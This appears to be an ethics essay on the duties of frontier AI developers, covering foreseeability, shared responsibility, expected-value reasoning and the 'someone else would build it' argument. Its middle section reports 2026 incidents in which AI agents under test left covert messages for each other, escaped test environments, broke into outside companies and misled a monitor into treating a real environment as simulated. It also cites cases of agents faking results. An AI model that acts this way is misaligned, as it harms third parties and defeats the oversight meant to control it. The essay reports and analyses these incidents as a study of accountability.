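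A frontier developer resembles the drug maker in its dealings with customers, who choose the product and can read its warnings. But it is more like the virus laboratory in relation to everyone else, because a catastrophe would also harm people who have never used AI, so a customer's acceptance of the terms of service can't justify the whole risk. A developer who says that someone else would build the same system anyway is in effect claiming to be more like the passer-by.

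### Whether the duty is too demanding

Singer's principle could require people in rich countries to give away most of what they own, which many philosophers take as evidence that the principle is wrong. In discussing the duty to share technology's benefits, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost of helping should be judged relative to the good it does, so even a large expense can be minor if it helps billions of people. They acknowledge that others, such as Richard Miller, think the absolute cost to the helper always matters.

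A developer can't rely much on this dispute, because its duty does not rest only on its ability to help. Nobody is forced to build frontier AI. A haulage firm that can't afford working brakes should take its lorries off the road, and it would be odd for the firm to complain that brakes were too much to ask. Its investors might lose everything they put in, which would be a real loss, but they chose that risk in the hope of profit, while the people in the lorry's path didn't choose theirs.

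The objection is stronger against a duty of care that never ends, since a developer could always run one more test. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a limited duty for developers of civilian AI that someone might use in a war. They argue that developers bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. Developers can reduce that responsibility by testing what their systems can do, watermarking the weights, and monitoring for use in conflicts.

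A list like this makes the duty manageable and seems reasonable for moderate risks, but it is less convincing for catastrophic ones. A developer could complete every item and still have a model it can't control, just as the captain could check every lifeboat before sailing into the hurricane. The duty requires only a limited amount of testing, but completing it doesn't entitle the developer to go ahead whatever the tests show.

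### Small probabilities of vast harm

Decision theorists usually rank actions by expected value, which Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, write as:

EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) × p(Sᵢ)

Here u(A|Sᵢ) is how good the result of action A would be if the world were in state Sᵢ, and p(Sᵢ) is the probability of that state. Very different bets can have the same expected value. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does a bet that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1.

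The formula causes trouble when the stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 expected deaths, which is serious but comparable to other dangers. If humanity would otherwise have had 10 million billion descendants, and their lives count too, the same chance amounts to 10 million expected lives lost. A far-fetched extinction scenario could then outweigh nearly every ordinary problem, including ones that are certain to kill people this year.

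Some people avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note. But a large risk can be divided into small ones. If a developer ignored any risk below 1 in 10,000, it could do a thousand training runs, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. It would ignore the risk from every run, although together they would carry a risk of about 1 percent.

Far-fetched stories can support either side. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that building AI leads to extinction, there may also be a one-in-a-billion chance that delaying it does, because AI would have stopped some future plague. Extinction would prevent a vast number of descendants in either case, so that number can't settle what to do. Someone has to judge which danger is more likely and how much a given precaution would reduce it. Jonas's heuristic of fear has the same problem, because building AI and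 not building it each have a worst case.

The case for precautions doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or distant descendants. Suppose that spending $10 million on security would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000. That would save 100 expected lives at $100,000 each, which is much less than governments in rich countries are often willing to spend to prevent a death. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for deciding whether to build a motorway barrier.

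Many AI researchers also take the danger seriously. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is weak evidence about the probability, because "could" covers both a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance, and the survey predates today's models. Druzin and colleagues accept that nobody knows the probability and appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. The principle is a good reply to a developer who wants proof before acting, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or how long to wait.

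### Who may decide what risks the public bears

The economist Milton Friedman objected in 1970 to executives who use company money for social purposes. He thought they were in effect taxing shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments. Likewise, nobody elected the heads of the AI companies, so perhaps they should obey the law and let governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

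This objection is partly right. A company has no authority to decide for the public that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is worth taking, however sincere its directors are. When Dario Amodei promises to wait until he has confidence in his systems, he doesn't explain why his confidence should be enough for people who had no say in the decision. If the objection holds, it is strongest against developers who go ahead on their own judgement.

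Obeying the law may still not be enough. A company that decides to be more careful than the law requires doesn't expose anyone to a new danger, so it needs much less authority than a company that decides to take a risk. A developer may also know of dangers that the law doesn't yet address. A drug maker that discovers a fatal side effect the week after its drug is approved can't keep quiet until the regulator notices. Even Friedman said that companies must compete without deception or fraud, which rules out selling a product while hiding its dangers.

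Governments have duties too. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life in international human rights law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although existing rules mostly deal with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. If they are right, governments that leave the matter to companies are failing in their duty. But that failure doesn't release companies from theirs, just as a factory still has to repair a leaking tank when the inspector misses it.

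Government approval would not fully replace consent either. An elected government can accept some risks on behalf of its citizens, who can vote it out. It has no such authority over the rest of the world, and a catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese model would also harm people in other countries. Only an agreement among many countries could give most of the people at risk even an indirect say.

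### Everyone's claim to the benefits

The people who bear AI's risks could also gain from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a universal claim to benefit from the technology, which covers even people who did nothing to develop it. The claim is to goods or services that people actually receive, since a theoretical opportunity would be of little use to someone without electricity. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, and the conclusion would place a considerable burden on the company.

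They give five arguments for the claim. People have human rights to things like health and education, which technology can help provide. Developers can do enormous good while giving up little by comparison. It is unfair that a child's prospects depend so heavily on where she is born, and better access to technology could narrow the gap. Every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries, so its inventors owe something in return. Finally, developers profit from a global economy whose rules are unjust, so they should help to put this right.

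No single argument supports the whole claim. The human rights argument applies only until people's basic needs are met, and critics dispute whether unfair luck creates duties for anyone in particular. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on the arguments in combination. They would let inventors earn more than others, but not keep all the benefit. Their model is the three-point seat belt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

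Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't discuss whether to delay AI, but their argument bears on that question. If AI would cure diseases, a developer that waits for more safety tests keeps the cures from people who have a claim to them. Suppose AI would prevent 2 million deaths in each year of use, and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 4,000. Someone who thinks the danger is several percent and that the extra year would be well spent would likely expect a reduction that large, but someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that the developer would run the same tests a year later and learn nothing, likely would not.

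The calculation counts a death from untreated disease the same as a death the developer causes. If creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one, as the example of the laboratory and its neighbour suggests, an even smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. The people who would die waiting still matter, and a developer may be able to help them without taking the larger risk, for example by releasing a tool that does one medical task while holding back a more general model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly suggest that developers can turn knowledge that could be used for harm into safer products instead of publishing it.

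The sick have a claim to benefit from the technology, so a company that says it must hurry because patients are dying should be able to show how its product will reach them, including those who can't pay.

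## What developers can foresee and control

Developers owe strangers precautions against a danger only if they could foresee it and do something about it. In 2026, AI models from four companies broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. The companies' accounts of what went wrong are some of the best evidence so far of how much developers can foresee and control.

### What counts as foreseeable

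In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords ruled on the case of a Scottish woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer had never met her, but it knew that somebody would drink what it bottled. Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure a neighbour, by which he meant anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this passage to AI developers.

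Whether someone is to blame for a harm depends on whether they could have foreseen it, not on whether they did. Trusilo and Danks imagine a machine that kills a stranger if a certain man ever takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If he has never heard of the machine, he isn't to blame for the death, although his breathing caused it. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

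The answer also depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one in. Nobody could have expected the explosion that followed, but the judges held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a developer only needs to know that its agents sometimes get around the rules of a test, not which security flaw they will find. Developers have known for years that agents do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

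### When a user chooses to do harm

A developer can foresee that some customers will misuse its models. But a company that makes hammers can foresee misuse too, and hardly anyone blames it when a buyer hits somebody with one. Trusilo and Danks consider this objection and reply that developers know AI has many uses, including violent ones. That reply is inadequate, because if foreseeing misuse were enough to make a company responsible, the hammer company would be responsible too.

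The buyer's free choice seems to matter. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a second person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. In 1948, however, an English court made a decorator pay for jewellery that a thief stole after the decorator left his client's front door unlocked. The thief chose freely, but the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The thief's guilt didn't cancel the decorator's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that they had to divide.

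A developer is more like the decorator when its model makes a serious crime much easier and the developer could reasonably have prevented this. Helping someone write a threatening letter adds little to what they could already do, but guiding a novice through making a virus adds a great deal, and the developer may be the only one in a position to refuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer refuse requests, but it chose to give up that control and can't use the loss as an excuse.

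Having many users also makes misuse more predictable. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in a million would use it to attack a water supply. The developer can expect about 100 such users, even though it can't tell who they are. Each one chooses freely, but the developer can still plan for the total, as an insurer plans for car thefts.

### What the companies knew in 2026

The breaches of 2026 happened while the companies were measuring how well their own models could find and exploit security flaws. No malicious user was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic had left out safeguards that their public products have, so they could see what the models could do without them.

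OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although the tests allowed neither. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, a security team repaired the system and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents soon regained access, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

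Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

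OpenAI's technical report followed on August 26, along with an investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so their investigation did not cover the missed warnings of May and June, which OpenAI described itself. It conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary the same day that they "should have". OpenAI conceded more in the summary, because "should have" admits a failure of duty as well as a missed opportunity.

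OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23, found three breaches the next day, started notifying the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The earliest of the three dated from April. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, in records its first search had missed, so its model had broken into a real system more than six months before the company knew.

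Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the breaches. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet, and in its written reasoning Claude mostly treated the real computers it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. When its researchers reran parts of the attack by Claude Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

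Meta disclosed much less. On August 5, it said that one of its models had hacked another company, which it didn't name. Huo (2026) called the statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Willison quotes a spokesperson who attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

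Google confirmed its cases after the other three companies had disclosed theirs. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. In a news report that Willison quotes, Google says that Gemini stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. If so, Gemini behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic's change of mind gives reason for caution about a company's first account.

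OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, while the models at Anthropic and Meta used a connection that someone had left open (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI's breach was therefore harder to foresee in detail, although OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave for weeks.

The next company will find it harder to claim it didn't know about the risk, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler called "no longer hypothetical" after the first two disclosures. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

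### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. OpenAI's missed warnings fit this description. One team saw the messages in May, the staff on call judged the alert in June, and the people leading the July repair didn't know what the first team had seen. Each of them may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

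Thompson thought officials are responsible for what they personally contribute unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have known. At OpenAI, this suggests that responsibility lies with whoever was supposed to pass warnings between teams, or with the executives if they had given nobody that job. The company has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

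The same problem arises between companies. Meta's spokesperson attributed the error to Irregular, while Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's approach protects outsiders better, because a company that takes it will check the connection itself even if its contractor has promised to do so.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine because the manufacturer knows how it works and controls what it does. If the machine learns, the manufacturer can no longer predict everything it will do, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

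The philosopher Sven Nyholm replied that these machines usually act in collaboration with people. In his example, which Clatterbuck and colleagues retell, an adult has a child rob a bank under his supervision. The child holds the gun, but the adult bears most or all responsibility because he manages the robbery and would step in if necessary. Nyholm applied the idea to two car crashes in 2016. It could make sense to hold a Tesla's driver accountable if the driver had instructions to watch the road and take over when needed. But if Google's engineers were monitoring a self-driving car that hit a bus, and its passenger couldn't take over, Google was at least partly responsible, as the company accepted. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, conclude that developers often share responsibility for what their agents do.

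OpenAI wasn't supervising its agents when they attacked Hugging Face and didn't know about the attack for a week, but that doesn't make it less responsible. An adult who gives a child a gun and goes home isn't less responsible than one who stays to watch. Before the agents did anything unpredictable, OpenAI had decided to run them and had chosen how long to let them work and which safeguards to leave out. Even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for some particular step an agent took, somebody can still be to blame for running the agent.

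### Collingridge's dilemma

Even careful developers cannot foresee every effect of a new technology. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Many cities, for example, learned the drawbacks of cars only after they had built suburbs that were hard to live in without one.

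Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later. For an AI developer, this favours offering a model through an API over publishing its weights, and testing it with a few customers before millions rely on it. It also counts against developers' habit of treating rapid adoption as proof of success, because every hospital that reorganizes its work around a model makes the model harder to withdraw.

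The dilemma is less severe when somebody acts on early warnings. In late May, OpenAI already had much of the information it needed, but nobody put it together. It could have stopped its tests then with little disruption. Three months later, it had paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### How 272 experts rated responsibility

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries who is responsible for dealing with 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before any of the breaches described here.

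Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far someone should lead efforts against a risk), capability (whether they have the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much they contribute to the harm). On a scale from 1 to 5, experts' median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public whom AI affects received only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The study is less clear about users, whose responsibility is at most moderate in its results but moderate to high in its discussion.

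The experts agreed about developers on most risks by a fairly strict standard, which required at least 90 percent of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to fall exactly on it. But they gave a single rating for whether developers ought to act, are able to act, or cause the harm, so a 5 could mean any of the three. The study therefore can't show whether the experts believed that developers are able to make AI safe.

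A survey can't settle a moral question, and Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data wouldn't resolve it. The panel also may not represent expert opinion well. Seventy-nine percent of its members came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

The survey is better evidence about what developers can foresee. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design, would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The figure may be much too high, because experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records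 do. But a danger doesn't have to be likely to be foreseeable, and developers have been warned of this one since the study appeared in June 2026. Assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts lowered their average estimate to 12 percent, so they thought people could reduce the danger but not remove it.

### "Ought implies can"

Most philosophers accept the principle, associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A developer might therefore argue that it has no duty to ensure that advanced AI is safe, because nobody yet knows how.

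This argument doesn't excuse the breaches of 2026, since the companies could have prevented most or all of them. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

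The argument is stronger for how a model behaves once the barriers around it fail. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and its researchers couldn't find a single root cause. When they recreated the Mythos 5 breach in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, a large improvement but still far from reliable.

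Adding more safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times should fail together once in 10,000 times. But one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If the same argument can mislead both the model and its monitor, the monitor adds little protection. Anthropic calls the whole subject "unsettled science".

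Whether this inability removes the duty depends on how the duty is worded. Let B mean that a company builds an advanced system, S that the system is reliably safe, and O that something ought to be so. The duty could take either of two forms:

- B → O(S): if the company builds the system, it then has a duty to make it safe.
- O(B → S): the company has a duty to see to it that, if it builds the system, the system is safe.

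Suppose S is impossible. If the company's duty is to do S once it decides to build the system, then "ought implies can" cancels the duty, and the company may build the system as long as it takes care. If its duty is either to do S or not to build, the duty remains, because the company can fulfil it by not building.

The best case for letting the company build starts from the fact that no technology is perfectly safe. A rule against building anything that might fail would leave the world without bridges or medicines. Developers may also need to build capable systems to learn how to control them, so a ban on building until someone knows how to do it safely could prevent anyone from learning how. Anthropic, for example, found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind its breaches, and it could hardly have discovered this without models capable of such reasoning.

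The case for not building is that a lack of ability is normally a reason to refrain. A surgeon who doesn't know how to perform an operation has no duty to perform it well, but she does have a duty not to attempt it on a patient who hasn't agreed to the experiment. It would be strange if that duty disappeared because no other surgeon knew how to do it either. Developers can also refrain, as OpenAI showed when it paused some of its training.

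The second form of the duty is more convincing if "safe" means a risk low enough to impose on people who haven't agreed to it, rather than zero risk. A careful bridge builder can meet that standard. Since reasonable care can also mean stopping, the two forms differ in practice mainly when nobody knows how large the danger is. In that case, a developer with only a duty of care could go ahead until there was good evidence that the danger was too great, while a developer with a duty to refrain until it can build safely would have to wait for good evidence that the danger was low enough.

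Going ahead is easier to defend when people can repair the damage from a failure, as they could after the known breaches, than when a failure could be catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The argument that developers learn by building supports building in steps small enough that a mistake is survivable. This requires a developer to estimate before each step roughly how dangerous the next model will be. Anthropic's checks failed to establish this even for models it had already trained.

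## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A company that can't make an AI system safe enough can choose not to build it. Developers who carry on often give the replaceability argument, which is that someone else would build the system anyway, probably with less care. If the argument is sound, a careful company is justified in building a dangerous technology, and perhaps even obliged to, because the world would be worse off if it stayed out.

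### How developers make the argument

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. Musk reasoned the same way when he launched xAI in 2023. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would build its own AI.

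Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes. It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The passage refers readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which makes the slightly different argument that safety researchers need the strongest models, because the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This second argument depends on the first, because researchers would not need to study dangerous systems that nobody was going to build.

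According to the replaceability argument, powerful AI is coming whatever a given company does, and that company is more careful than whoever would take its place, so its presence lowers the total risk. The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because a careful company can still make everyone develop AI faster.

### Whether it is coming regardless

No single company could prevent advanced AI by refusing to build it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic had closed that month, its rivals would probably have matched its best model by the following summer.

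It is much less clear that advanced AI would arrive on the same schedule if all the companies held back. When five companies each say that the others would go ahead, each treats the other four's behavior as fixed, although they are all making the same choice for the same reason. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei described the passage to powerful AI as "inevitable" in January, yet by September he was asking companies and governments to slow it down. These positions are consistent only if people can delay powerful AI but cannot prevent it.

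People who make this argument usually point to China, since American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If that is right, Chinese progress depends partly on the American developers who cite it as an excuse. How much it depends on them is uncertain, and a Chinese company with enough chips could presumably make progress by itself.

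### Whether the company is more careful

Anthropic can point to some restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field. It released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally doesn't publish research that would mainly make models more capable.

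Critics think this restraint didn't last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. The company later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak complains that the company's 2023 statement doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster. Anthropic's care also did not prevent its models from breaking into outside systems in 2026, as models from OpenAI, Google and Meta did.

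The replaceability argument depends on a careful company being able to prevent harm that a less careful one would cause. In 2023, Anthropic described three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are already nearly good enough, so a less careful company would probably avoid catastrophe too. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so a careful company's system would be as dangerous as anyone else's. The argument works well only in the intermediate situation, where safety is hard but achievable. Anthropic wrote that it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic situation until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. On that assumption, the best reason to stay at the frontier is to collect evidence that would persuade everyone to stop.

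### When joining does more harm than good

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", an effect that trades off against any reduction in risk.

Suppose that without the careful company, the first advanced AI system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company builds it first, the chance is only 10 percent, but the company has just a 30 percent chance of being first. If joining changed nothing else, the total risk would be:

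0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

If joining also brings advanced AI forward, and each lost year of preparation multiplies everyone's risk by 1.25, then the risk after t lost years is 17% × 1.25^t. It returns to 20 percent when t is about 0.73, so joining does net harm if it brings advanced AI forward by more than about nine months. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Chance of being first | How much care lowers the company's own risk | Total risk before any speed-up | Joining does net harm if it saves everyone more than |
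|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | By half | 14% | 19 months |
| 30% | By half | 17% | 9 months |
| 60% | By a tenth | 18.8% | 3 months |
| 30% | By a tenth | 19.4% | 7 weeks |

A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals has almost no room to speed them up. But the calculation so far leaves out the company's influence on its rivals, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top" and considers the main benefit. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If Anthropic's example made every rival a tenth safer, the 17 percent in the second row would fall to 15.6, and the limit would rise from nine months to 13.

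Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees, though he says this works less powerfully. A company slightly behind the frontier could therefore keep part of the benefit while putting less pressure on its rivals, as Anthropic roughly did in 2022.

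Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field. Companies are only a few months apart, which suggests that its direct effect is small at any given moment, but each release also gives rivals a reason to spend more and release sooner, and these effects could add up over several years. However, some of Anthropic's engineers and chips would have gone to its rivals if it had never existed. Amodei says the company's record validates its strategy, but without an estimate of the speed-up, nobody can tell from that record whether the company is above or below the limit.

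### When every company thinks it is the careful one

People are poor judges of their own caution. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88 percent of a group of American students considered themselves safer than the group's median driver, although at most half could be right. AI companies are even more tempted to overrate their own caution, because believing they are more careful than their rivals lets them justify building the product.

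Suppose one company has started a race to build advanced AI and three others are considering joining. All four are in fact equally dangerous, with a 20 percent risk, but each newcomer believes that it is twice as safe as the others and has a 30 percent chance of being first. Each would bring advanced AI forward by six months, well under the nine-month limit, so each expects its entry to lower the danger by about a twentieth. If all three join, they bring the date forward by 18 months and the risk rises to 28 percent.

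The industry's history looks uncomfortably similar. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found a more careful company, and Musk offered xAI as a safer choice than OpenAI or Google. One of these founders may have been right about his own company, but none replaced the developer he distrusted, and all the companies still compete at the frontier.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether the step would do good. If it is actually harmful, it happens as soon as one of them misjudges it. With five actors who each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

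1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

So a harmful step would happen 41 percent of the time, even though each actor judges correctly nine times in ten. In a real example from biology, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, although nearly all of his colleagues thought it far too early to try.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of the whole group and be reluctant to act alone. If the five actors went ahead only when at least three approved, the chance of the harmful step would fall below 1 percent. AI companies would gain less from a vote, because they hire each other's staff and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, a vote would leave the chance at 10 percent, so a useful vote would have to include people from outside the industry.

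The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone will build a dangerous system, which supports the replaceability argument. But it should also make a company doubt its own decision to go ahead, because the first actor to move tends to have the most optimistic estimate.

### Bandits, gunmen and a chemist

Philosophers discussed these excuses long before AI companies used them. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village of 100 people, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. In the first week, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody would notice the bean he took. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, however small his effect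 on any one villager. By the same reasoning, if five companies each bring advanced AI forward by six months, each is responsible for its share of the two and a half years of preparation lost, even if six months seems insignificant.

If one bandit stayed at home, however, the beans he would have eaten would stay in the bowls, whereas the replaceability argument claims that someone else would eat them. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that both still acted wrongly, because an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. A Minnesota court took a similar view in 1920, when a railway's fire merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property.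 It held that the railway was liable even if the other fire would have burned everything.

This defeats the excuse that a disaster would have happened anyway. It isn't an objection to a company that lowers the danger. Such a company is more like someone who joins the gunmen to spoil their aim. Whether a given company is doing that is a factual question that depends on the unknown speed-up discussed above.

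Bernard Williams's example is closer to what Anthropic says about itself. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he described George, a chemist with a family to support, who can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more zealously. If only results count, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more consideration to weigh, and ignores the difference between what George does and what other people do.

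George could do good by working slowly, but a frontier company that works slowly soon loses much of its influence, so it has to work much as the zealot would. Williams's point about conviction has little force in Amodei's case, because he wants advanced AI to exist in the hope that it will cure diseases. It applies better to an engineer who thinks no company should build such systems but takes the job to keep out someone worse.

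### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the atomic bomb in Britain because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944. At the end of that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that others had stayed most often out of scientific curiosity. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

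The Manhattan Project scientists had an unusually strong version of the replaceability argument, because they feared that Hitler would build the bomb first. But the German army had given up on building one in 1942, so for more than two years the scientists were racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. AI developers who point to China have better information, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Those tests show how far behind the Chinese companies are, but not what they would do if American companies slowed down.

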